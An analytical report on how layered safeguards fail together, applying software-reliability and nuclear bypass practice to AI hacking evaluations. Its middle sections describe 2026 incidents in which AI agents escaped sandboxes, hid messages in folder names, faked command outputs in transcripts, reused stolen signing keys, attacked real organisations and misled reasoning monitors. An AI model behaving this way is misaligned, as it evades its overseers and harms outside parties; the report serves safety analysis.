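They give each input x a difficulty, θ(x), which is the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programmers who work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

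P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The squared average is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is never negative. Programs from separate teams therefore fail together at least as often as independent programs would, and their failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

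The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Suppose that 99% of inputs get past a layer with probability 0.001, but the other 1% get past it with probability 0.5. The layer's average failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599.

With two such layers, and the same inputs hard for both, the chance that both fail is

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025.

Multiplying the average rates would give 0.00599², or about 0.000036. The true figure is some 70 times higher.

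| Number of layers | Failures per million inputs, if independent | Failures per million inputs, with the same hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,990 | 5,990 |
| 2 | 36 | 2,501 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 625 |

Each extra layer only halves the number of joint failures, because nearly all of them come from the 1% of inputs that are hard, and a hard input has a 50% chance of getting past each layer. With two layers, making both perfect on the easy 99% would prevent about one joint failure per million inputs, while halving the chance that a hard input gets past each layer would prevent about 1,900.

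If an attacker sent only hard inputs, the layers would fail independently again, because all the inputs would be equally difficult. But a quarter of the attacks would get past both layers.

The formula explains why failures coincide, but engineers cannot use it to predict how often two particular programs will fail together. It describes an average over every program that people might have written, which nobody can measure for a new project. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between the versions they actually have.

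### When different methods have different weaknesses

The variance enters the formula because both programmers find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulties, θA and θB, and

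P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example above, suppose each layer still has trouble with 1% of inputs, but the two sets don't overlap. Each layer fails as often as before, but both fail together on only about 11 inputs in a million, compared with 36 if their failures were independent. If even a tenth of each layer's hard inputs are also hard for the other layer, both fail on about 260 inputs in a million.

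Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They mention one negative covariance, in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but call the case contrived. They do expect different methods to have somewhat different difficulties, which should make joint failures rarer than if both teams used the same method. But choosing a different method can still leave a manager worse off if it produces much less reliable programs.

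Safeguards with different jobs may not fail independently. For example, an aircraft may have instruments that estimate its speed in two different ways, so that one physical fault is unlikely to affect both. But the programmers who write the software to process the two sets of readings may still struggle with the same situations.

Keeping teams apart also makes some errors harder to catch. Airbus used software from separate teams in the flight controls of its A320. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the system engineers, who together catch errors in the requirements that would otherwise go into every version.

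### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Because AI models write code cheaply, people are again experimenting with writing many versions of one program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Developers also use language models to check other models' work. Both practices work best if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and measured how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, when random guessing would have given 33%. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% for guessing.

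On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about seven percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture about eight points more. These effects are modest compared with the 42% average. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

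These figures don't show how often a second model is wrong when the first is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with a measure that subtracts the agreement two models would reach by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right, or both wrong, on 82% of questions, so only agreement above that level counts as similarity. The full measure also accounts for how likely each model is to give each wrong answer.

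One of the two studies sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this similarity. Both studies used mostly multiple-choice tests, and neither established why better models make similar mistakes.

Several studies from 2026 measured how much choosing a different model helps. *Hidden Clones* tested 17 models on questions about images, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested small models on rough numerical estimates, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested AI judges on picking the better of two answers. The table shows the correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly.

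| Task | Same model or family | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 0.67 (same family) | 0.53 (different families) |
| Rough numerical estimates | 0.91 (same model, asked twice) | 0.59 (any two models) |
| Judging answers | 0.40 (two Gemini models) | 0.42 (leading models from different companies) |

Asking the same model again is a very weak check. With a correlation of 0.91 between its answers, averaging 30 of them is about as good as averaging 1.1 independent answers. Choosing a model from another company helped with images but made no difference among the leading judges. Older models from three companies were even less independent at forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

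The correlation was much lower, at 0.07, between a leading judge and an open-weight judge, a model whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers suspect that leading models make similar mistakes because they have similar abilities. That would fit the two studies from 2025, but the experiment could not identify the cause.

An average correlation can also hide the worst cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found 16 that every model got wrong. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs would have predicted fewer than one. The gap remained with only one model from each company. Counts this small are sensitive to errors in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong, but Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts this pattern if a few questions are hard for every model.

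Questions like these are a particular problem for majority votes. If 60% of models get a question wrong, a vote among three independently chosen models gets it wrong about 65% of the time, and adding voters makes the result worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 98.4% of its questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Safeguards usually work differently from a vote, because one layer that blocks an attack is enough, but a second layer still adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first.

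### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers could try to make a model safer by training it in several ways, but of the alignment techniques that Dung and Mai compared, the cheapest ones share the most ways they can fail.

Three of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai examined fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. A variant has an AI model do the rating, following written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai find that these three techniques share almost all their failure modes. For example, all three could fail if a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

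Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the two systems collude. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. It is not vulnerable to collusion, but a model that became deceptive early on might fool it. Both could still fail if a model carries its training over to new situations in dangerous ways, a weakness of six of the seven techniques.

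The techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses also sacrifice the most capability. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have a reason to prefer techniques that sacrifice less capability but share more weaknesses.

If two techniques share a failure mode, the same condition can make both fail, though it may not. Goel and colleagues cite the case of unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it to complement refusal training, but later work found that the two have similar effects on a model, so using both may add less protection than it seems to.

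### A monitor related to the model it watches

A classifier or monitor is often itself a language model, and an AI company may find it most convenient to use one related to the model it is testing. Experiments with AI judges suggest that such a monitor would be too lenient. Kim and colleagues found that judges scored less accurate models too highly, especially models from the judge's own company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

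Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. One judge from the Qwen family scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

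A monitor has some advantages over these judges. It can use evidence the tested model never had, such as network records, and recognising a dangerous action may be easier than deciding what to do in the model's place. But if the monitor mainly reads the model's reasoning, both rely on the same evidence and will often fail in the same situations, as when Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident.

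Littlewood and Miller's formula gives a rough estimate of how often correlated errors would make both safeguards fail, because the covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Suppose a model misjudges one situation in 100, for instance by taking a real company for a simulated one, and its monitor also misjudges one in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one situation in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.42, like that between leading judges from different companies, both would be wrong in about 43 of 10,000, and with a correlation of 0.07, in about eight.

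A less capable monitor could therefore be the better choice. If its correlation with the model were 0.07 and it misjudged five situations in 100, both would be wrong in about 20 situations in 10,000, less than half as many as with the more accurate monitor. The less capable monitor would remain the better choice until it misjudged about one situation in six.

The correlations in this example may not hold for rarer errors, since the judges were wrong on about one comparison in nine. They seem to carry over to safety questions, however. When the leading judges compared answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human judgements about harmful and harmless answers, their accuracy fell from 89% to 68%, but the correlation between their errors was still about 0.41.

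## How do the layers of an AI evaluation depend on one another, and how much does it matter?

Layers that make similar mistakes often fail together, but layers can also depend on one another because of how people set up and run a test. This happened in four ways in the incidents of 2026. Removing one safeguard left containment with more attempts to stop. Several barriers relied on the same service. One out-of-date belief led testers to relax several safeguards at once. One agent's discoveries helped other agents get out.

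### More attempts for containment to stop

A sandbox can become more likely to leak, even if it is no weaker, because the model inside attacks more often. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models attacked computers outside their task up to 100 or more times as often under a plain research prompt as in the Codex product setup. At 100 times the rate, a sandbox would face a year's worth of product-setup attacks in less than four days. A sandbox that has held a product for a year with no escapes has therefore faced only a small share of the attacks it would face in a hacking test.

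This can happen even if the layers share no weakness. Each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but there are more attempts. Testers can easily miss the change because they usually count runs, not attempts.

Other features of a hacking test also increase the number of attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that these tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. AISI's prompt told its agents not to give up if their first approach failed, according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

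The choice of tasks may have mattered almost as much as the prompt. ExploitGym's unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If escape attempts followed the same pattern, leaving out the unsolved tasks would have prevented roughly nine in ten attempts. It would also have made the test less able to detect a big improvement, because a better model might be the first to solve some of those tasks.

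These effects can multiply. Suppose a bare prompt makes attempts 100 times as common, longer runs triple them and broken tasks quadruple them. Containment then has to stop 1,200 times as many attempts as before. Each decision may look reasonable to the person who makes it, and it may be nobody's job to work out the total.

### One service behind several barriers

OpenAI's agents used the shared login for fetching software packages to build their first message board. In June they exploited a flaw in how the package service renewed logins to turn the shared login into an administrator login. The same login had weakened both the separation between runs and the limits on what any run could do to the service.

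The service was also a possible route into other tests. From 9 July, an agent used it to replace a trusted software image with one of its own. A test machine that fetched the image after that could have run the agent's code, even if no agent in that test had seen the message board. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

Even the record of the test depended partly on containment. Greenblatt and his co-investigators found that agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. An agent could then run one command while the transcript showed another. OpenAI said the tampering it saw did not affect its monitors' logs. That is hard to reconcile with the faked outputs in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors used a different record. The log did record the agents' preparations for the tampering, so a careful reader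 could have noticed them.

A shared service sets a minimum level of risk, however good the barriers that rely on it are. Suppose an agent can take over the service on one attempt in 1,000, and doing so gets it past both a container and a network control. Both barriers will then fail together on at least one attempt in 1,000, even if each is otherwise perfect. Testing them separately might not reveal this. OpenAI now warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that people miss when they assess each weakness alone.

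### One belief behind several relaxed safeguards

AISI expected its agents to behave like earlier models, so it left the internet open and did not tell them to leave real people alone. The internet controls and the prompt shared no equipment, but both decisions depended on that expectation. When Mythos 5 behaved worse than expected, both turned out to be wrong at once.

OpenAI says something similar about its network controls, which it had based on its "understanding of the threat at the time". Anthropic seems to have misjudged the test more than the model. In its July account, Anthropic observed that a hacking exercise may appear low-risk because all its targets are fictional.

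That belief may help explain a surprising gap in Anthropic's defences. In April the company began a large effort to improve its security and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and tightened the environments its workloads ran in. But Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

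A mistaken belief about a model affects every run of that model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two barriers each miss one attempt in 1,000 by a model of the expected skill, and one in 10 by a much more skilled model. Suppose also that one new model in 10 is much more skilled than the testers expect. Averaged over all models, both barriers fail together on about one attempt in 1,000, whereas multiplying their average miss rates would give about one in 8,400.

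The average is also misleading. If each model makes 100 attempts, the testers should expect about 0.0001 escapes from a model of the expected skill, but 1 from a much more skilled model. Nine evaluations in a row without an escape would be very weak evidence about the tenth. Past evaluations are reassuring only if the next model is similar to the previous ones, and evaluators run these tests because they don't know whether it is.

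### One escape that helps other runs

Testers usually treat each run as a fresh attempt by a model that knows nothing about the other runs, but OpenAI's agents did not stay separate. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service, the agents began writing messages in folder names instead of in files, and more than 50 agents found the new message board within a few hours.

Working together also led the agents to take risks that an agent working alone has no reason to take. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test but might teach the others something. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers that had little of their computing budget left. Greenblatt and his colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar skill would probably not have managed alone.

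Discoveries also passed from one model to another. The agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran on a different internal model from those that had led the Hugging Face attack. The later agents found a signing key left over from the earlier activity, along with the code to use it, and made themselves a new administrator login. Stopping the first group of agents would not have prevented this, because the key and code were still on the service.

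AISI's agents shared discoveries through public posts on GitHub. A sandbox around each run would not have prevented this, because the agents had permission to use the internet and the posts were outside AISI's systems.

### When the test measures the skill of escaping

A hacking test has a further problem, because it measures the same skill that defeats containment. On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI itself with the skill that ExploitGym tests. They noticed that their machine's operating system had a recently published flaw, downloaded an attack that used the flaw, adapted it to their machine and took control of the machine.

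Most other tests of dangerous knowledge have less of this problem. Getting better at answering questions about growing a virus doesn't make a model better at escaping a sandbox. In a hacking test, however, containment is weakest against the models that score highest, and those are the models whose scores matter most.

Improvements in a model's skill also affect several barriers at once. If a new model gets past each of two independent barriers three times as often as the previous model did, it gets past both nine times as often. Testers who allowed for only a threefold increase would underestimate the risk by a factor of three.

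This problem contributed much less to the other two incidents, in which the models already had internet access. Anthropic's models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's agents, however, found and used previously unknown flaws, so a less skilled model might have stayed contained.

### Would the production safeguards have prevented the incidents?

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that the safeguards on their released products would have stopped what happened. Their claims cover several safeguards, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

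The claims about misuse classifiers are the easiest to believe. In September, Anthropic reported a test of its July claim and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth.

But an evaluator can't measure hacking with such classifiers on, because they would block it. Anthropic's July claim also applies only to its generally available models. In August the company was still letting some partners use Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried it most, without cyber safeguards.

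OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is more useful to evaluators because they can keep a prompt that sets limits without blocking the test. But OpenAI says only that the tendency to attack outside computers "can drop" to less than 1% of its earlier level, which leaves open how often the drop is that large. It has not said how many runs it tried. If a model attacked in 5% of runs under the research prompt, a hundredfold reduction would leave one attack in 2,000 runs. OpenAI would need about 6,000 runs without an attack to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that.

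The figure may also come from the wrong model. The internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI stopped running it on 25 July. OpenAI created the new test after the incident and does not name the models it tested. A product prompt might have less effect on a model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, or on agents receiving messages from hundreds of others, which OpenAI considers one of the causes of the incident. The prompt for ExploitGym already told the agents to use only the intended vulnerability, and many spent days trying to get round that rule.

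OpenAI's action reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in records of the incident. But OpenAI has not said how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged, and there could be many in a hacking test. The records also cannot show what an agent would have done next if the reviewer had blocked it.

The response to a flag could matter more than how many actions the reviewer flags. Suppose an attack takes five dangerous steps, and the reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each attempt at a step, independent of the others. If the first flag ends the run, the attack succeeds once in 100,000 tries (0.1⁵). If a flag only blocks the action and the agent can try each step ten times, the attack succeeds about 12% of the time. In Codex, the reviewer blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it, but an unattended test has no user to ask.

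OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. That would probably have been early enough to protect Hugging Face, but it might not have protected a Modal customer whose application the agents were also using. The agents were running commands in that application by the morning of 9 July, and they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. An alert on the evening of 9 July would therefore fit OpenAI's claim but come too late for the Modal customer.

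An alert also has to lead someone to stop the test. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count three earlier occasions when OpenAI staff saw part of the problem. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after an alert might have changed the outcome, but a faster monitor under the old rules might not have.

The outside evidence on these monitors is limited and not very encouraging. Greenblatt's review did not cover how well the safeguards worked. METR later ran a pilot exercise to stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). These findings make it unwise to assume that the monitor would catch the next attack, though they don't show that it would have missed the one in July.

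Anthropic found that its new monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably, and that the reviewer in its coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents. The monitors that Mythos 5's reasoning misled did worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, after studying the AISI incident. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and they found similar results in models from other companies.

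Together, these tests are good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered, but much weaker evidence of how reliable those safeguards are, because both companies chose and tested them knowing what the attacks looked like. A fair estimate of reliability would need attacks that the monitors' builders had not seen.

### A calculation with 10,000 runs

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates for any real test. Suppose a model takes a hacking test 10,000 times and tries once to get out in 1% of the runs. That makes 100 attempts. Two barriers each miss one attempt in 100, and a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, so by the beta-factor formula both fail together with probability 0.00108. The expected number of escapes is

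10,000 × 0.01 × 0.00108 = 0.108.

The table compares this with what would happen if safeguards such as a product prompt made attempts a hundred times rarer, or if the barriers failed independently.

| Safeguards that reduce attempts | Barriers | Attempts | Expected escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Share a weakness | 100 | 0.11 |
| Off | Independent | 100 | 0.01 |
| On | Share a weakness | 1 | 0.001 |
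| On | Independent | 1 | 0.0001 |

Switching off the safeguards multiplies the expected number of escapes by 100, and the shared weakness multiplies it by about 11. A tester who overlooked both would expect about a thousandth of the true number.

An expected 0.11 escapes means roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one run escapes. A tester might accept that for a single evaluation. But over 141,006 runs, the number in Anthropic's first review, the same rates would give about 1.5 expected escapes. The rate of attempts could also easily be higher than 1%. At OpenAI, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the message board, although joining it didn't amount to trying to escape.

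In this example, restoring the safeguards reduces risk more than making the barriers independent. The comparison assumes the remaining attempts are no more dangerous than the ones prevented, which may be too optimistic. Suppose 99 of the 100 attempts are casual, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of success, and the other comes from a determined agent with a 9.8% chance. The expected number of escapes is again about 0.11. If a prompt prevents only the 99 casual attempts, attempts fall by 99% but expected escapes fall by only 9%. OpenAI's figure is a reduction in attacks, so it can't be converted directly into a reduction in escapes.

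The table also assumes the runs are separate. If one agent gets out and shows others how, the chance of at least one escape stays at about 10%, but many more runs may follow. Suppose each first escape leads to 200 more, or 2% of the runs. The expected number of escapes then rises from 0.11 to about 20. Most evaluations would still have no escapes, and a few would have hundreds.

Sharing partial progress can also make the first escape more likely. Suppose that the two barriers are completely independent, and that when an agent gets past the outer defences of the first, it leaves behind a login that lets every later agent skip it. The group now needs only two successes in 100 attempts, one against each barrier. With a 1% chance of success each time, the probability of this is

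1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.26.

Without sharing, the chance would be about 1%. In this example, sharing progress between runs increases the risk more than the shared weakness in the table, which raised the chance of an escape to about 10%. An evaluator who made the two barriers independent but let the runs communicate would leave the larger problem unsolved.

Reducing the number of attempts is especially valuable when runs can share progress, because a hundredfold cut then reduces the risk of an escape by far more than a hundredfold. With one attempt expected instead of 100, a run rarely has earlier progress to build on, and the chance of an escape falls from 26% to well below one in 1,000.

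### Why 6 in 141,006 and 10 in 122 are not comparable

Real rates would improve this calculation, and two published figures look like candidates. Anthropic first reported six break-ins in 141,006 runs (0.004%), and AISI reported harmful actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, but that does not mean its tests were that much more dangerous.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. AISI counted any run in which an agent acted against real people or organisations beyond the scope of the test, even if the attempt failed. AISI's most serious cases were failed attempts, so its count might be much lower by Anthropic's standard.

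The agents' starting conditions also differed. Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access, and many may never have discovered that they did. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The mix of models differed too. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten AISI runs in which agents misbehaved.

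The total number of runs depends on where the investigators looked. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in one in 23,500 runs. After widening the search, it had found seven such runs among about 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell because the wider search included many transcripts from work unrelated to hacking, not because the tests had become safer.

Both figures also combine events that were not independent. Four of Anthropic's first six runs involved attacks on the same company in the same exercise. At AISI, later agents used accounts and files that an earlier one had left. A standard margin of error assumes that every run is independent, so it would make both rates look more precise than they are.

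Neither figure measures containment, because the internet was open in both cases. To measure it, an evaluator would have to count how often models tried to get past a working barrier and how often they succeeded.

### Were these just misconfigurations?

One objection to this analysis is that the incidents had simpler causes. O'Brien (2026) argues in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that they revealed flaws in the evaluations, not rogue models. Anthropic took a similar view in July before it revised its assessment. If someone left a connection open by mistake, the obvious remedy is to close it, and analyzing the dependence between layers may seem to add nothing.

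The objection is partly right. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if Irregular's tests had been isolated as intended. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so its reliance on the models' behaviour was obvious. Neither case had a second network barrier that could have failed along with the first. An engineer would call this a single point of failure rather than a common-cause failure.

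One misconfiguration was enough to cause harm because Anthropic had been, by its own account, "largely relying on a single layer of defense" when it needed several. It later checked its recent evaluations and found various other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, none of which had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Such mistakes are evidently common, so a test has to remain safe when one occurs.

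The mistake in Irregular's tests affected the network and also led to the false assurance in the prompt. If the same people had set up a second barrier based on the same belief, it might have been open too.

Bad setups also don't fully explain the models' actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in simulated versions of AISI's test even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. AISI published the exact prompt from the original incident, and Schneier on Security offers a more charitable reading, in which the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. Both readings could be true, since a model can exploit a loophole while knowing that the result would be harmful. Which one is right matters little for containment. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

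The objection fits OpenAI's incident least well, because the agents got out through previously unknown flaws that no check of the settings would have revealed. OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes, or from a change to a system that does not seem relevant to security. Someone who finds such a gap afterwards may well call it a misconfiguration, but until then it is an unnoticed connection between layers.

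OpenAI also tried the remedy the objection recommends. In early July it fixed the faults it knew about, but its barriers still depended on the package service, and agents soon got out through another flaw in that service.

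## What do other industries require when a safeguard is switched off?

Nuclear and chemical plants also deliberately switch safeguards off temporarily, usually to test or repair them. Engineers call this a bypass. The plants' rules cover how long a bypass may last, what must still work in the meantime, and how staff confirm that the safeguard is back in service.

### One generator out of service

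An American nuclear plant typically has four sources of electricity for its safety equipment: two grid connections and two emergency diesel generators. Its licence sets limiting conditions for operation, which are the minimum equipment that must work while the reactor runs. If the plant falls below this minimum, the federal regulation *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* (eCFR) requires it to shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that its licence permits.

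The usual remedy is to repair the equipment within a fixed period, called the allowed outage time. The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980) calls this period a "temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion", the rule that a safety system must still work after any one part fails. With one generator out, the plant no longer meets that rule.

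The NRC's *AC Sources*, a model set of limits for Westinghouse reactors, gives the steps that follow when one generator is out of service.

1. Within an hour, staff check the grid connections, and they repeat the check every eight hours.
2. Staff look for safety equipment on the other generator's side that is also out of service. If they find any, they have four hours to count its counterpart on the first side as out too.
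3. Within 24 hours, staff either establish that the other generator does not share the fault or start it to see whether it works.
4. Within 72 hours, staff return the generator to service. If they can't, they have six more hours to stop the nuclear reaction.

The second step catches a combination of faults that is easy to miss. Suppose generator A is broken and pump B is under repair. A list of faults would show only one generator and one pump. But pump A relies on generator A for emergency power, so the plant would have neither pump if the grid failed. Staff therefore count both pumps as out, and a stricter limit applies.

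The time limits also depend on which sources remain.

| Out of service | Time allowed before shutdown must begin |
|---|---|
| One generator, or one grid connection | 72 hours |
| Both grid connections | 24 hours |
| One generator and one grid connection | 12 hours |
| Both generators | 2 hours |
| Three or more of the four sources | None |

In three of these rows, the plant still has two working sources, but the limits range from 2 to 24 hours. The shortest limit applies when both generators are out, probably because a single grid failure would then remove both remaining sources. An evaluator who counted only the remaining safeguards would treat all three cases alike.

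Plants also test the generators when nothing is wrong. Staff normally start each one every month, and every ten years they start them all at once. Starting them together could reveal a dependence that separate tests would miss. Staff also check that a real emergency signal overrides a generator's test mode and makes the generator available again.

### Adding up the risk of several outages

In its 1980 letter, the NRC acknowledged that most time limits cover one outage at a time, because there are too many combinations to list. A later rule, paragraph (a)(4) of 10 CFR 50.65, took effect on 28 November 2000 and helps to fill this gap. It requires a plant to "assess and manage the increase in risk" before starting maintenance, as quoted in the NRC's *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants*.

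The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) calculates that increase as

added risk = increase in the yearly rate of core damage × hours out of service ÷ 8,760,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Suppose that losing a generator raises the rate by 6 in 100,000 per year, and losing a steam-driven cooling pump raises it by 4 in 100,000. If the plant repairs them one after the other, taking 72 hours for each, the added risk is about 0.8 in a million. But the steam-driven pump is also what cools the reactor if all electricity fails. With both out together, the rate might rise by 90 in 100,000, and 72 hours would add about 7.4 in a million. The same two repairs would then carry nine times the risk, even if each stayed within its own time limit.

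When a plant gets this calculation wrong, the NRC rates the mistake by how far the plant underestimated the risk. If the plant made no assessment, all of the added risk counts. This is reasonable because people who don't know about a risk are unlikely to shorten the job or take extra care. Failing to update an assessment when conditions change also counts as a deficiency. AISI made a similar mistake when it kept allowing open internet access as models improved.

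The NRC lowers its estimate of the risk from an outage when a plant takes actions to reduce that risk, such as warning operators or shortening the work. It divides the estimate by about three for one or two kinds of action, and by ten for three or more. The NRC adopted these factors as a convention because the benefits are hard to measure, so evaluators should not treat them as evidence of how much a warning or a shorter test would help.

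### Bypasses in chemical plants

Chemical plants and refineries have automatic systems that, for example, shut a valve when pressure gets too high. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, covers five aspects of bypassing them.

- Authorisation: a responsible person approves each bypass, staff record it in a log, and keys or passwords stop anyone else from making one.
- Compensating measures: the process may continue only if a hazard analysis shows that temporary measures reduce the risk enough.
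- Time limit: the plant decides in advance how long the safeguard may stay bypassed.
- Alarm: operators get an alert, or follow a procedure, that makes them aware of the bypass.
- Restoration: staff remove the bypass and confirm that the safeguard works again.

A compensating measure replaces some of the protection that the bypass removes. Suppose dangerous pressure occurs once in ten years and the automatic system fails to stop it one time in 100, which gives one accident in 1,000 years. During an eight-hour repair, an operator watches a pressure gauge instead and would miss the danger one time in ten. The accident rate is ten times as high during the repair, but those eight hours add less than 1% to the year's risk. If staff forget to restore the system and the operator keeps watching for a year, that year's risk is ten times as high.

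When an operator watches a gauge in place of a safeguard whose sensor is under repair, the gauge must not use that sensor. Otherwise the compensating measure has the same fault as the safeguard it replaces. For the same reason, evaluators who rely on a monitor while a filter is off should ask what the monitor shares with the sandbox.

A compensating measure can also justify a longer outage. Under one plant's version of the NRC's *AC Sources*, staff normally have seven days to restore a generator. They may take 14 days if they are cleaning its main fuel tank, but only while the smaller tank beside the generator stays above its low-level alarm.

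### A failed part makes its partner suspect

If staff take generator A out for planned maintenance, they have learned nothing new about generator B. If A fails unexpectedly, B may have the same fault. Suppose each generator fails on one demand in 100, and 2% of failures have a cause that also disables the other. After A fails, the chance that B will fail is

β + (1 − β)Q = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298.

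B's chance of failing is therefore about 3% after an unexplained failure of A, compared with 1% during planned maintenance. Before either outage, the chance that both would fail on a given demand was about 0.03%.

*Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to make this estimate. An analyst who is sure the cause was not shared leaves B's chance of failing near 1%. One who cannot rule out a shared cause uses the 3% figure. The most cautious analyst assumes every possible shared failure has happened, which makes B certain to fail.

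Engineers disagree about how much a successful test of B should change the estimate. Risk-monitoring software from the company where Bäckström and colleagues work lets staff rule out a shared cause after such a test. The NRC does not allow this when it looks back at a plant's mistakes. Its *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure in the Significance Determination* argues that a shared cause can damage two machines in different ways. Careless procedures might leave one valve with a wrongly set switch and another with badly fitted packing, so checking the second valve's switch would miss the bad packing.

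In one of the NRC's examples, a generator failed because paint had made its fuel controls stick. Staff had not checked that the generator still worked after maintenance, and the same oversight could have affected the other generator, even though nobody had recently painted it.

Both approaches make sense for their purposes. The NRC wants to know how dangerous the plant's bad practice was, and the practice was no safer just because the second generator happened to work. An operator deciding whether to keep the reactor running wants to know whether the second generator works now, and a successful test is evidence that it does.

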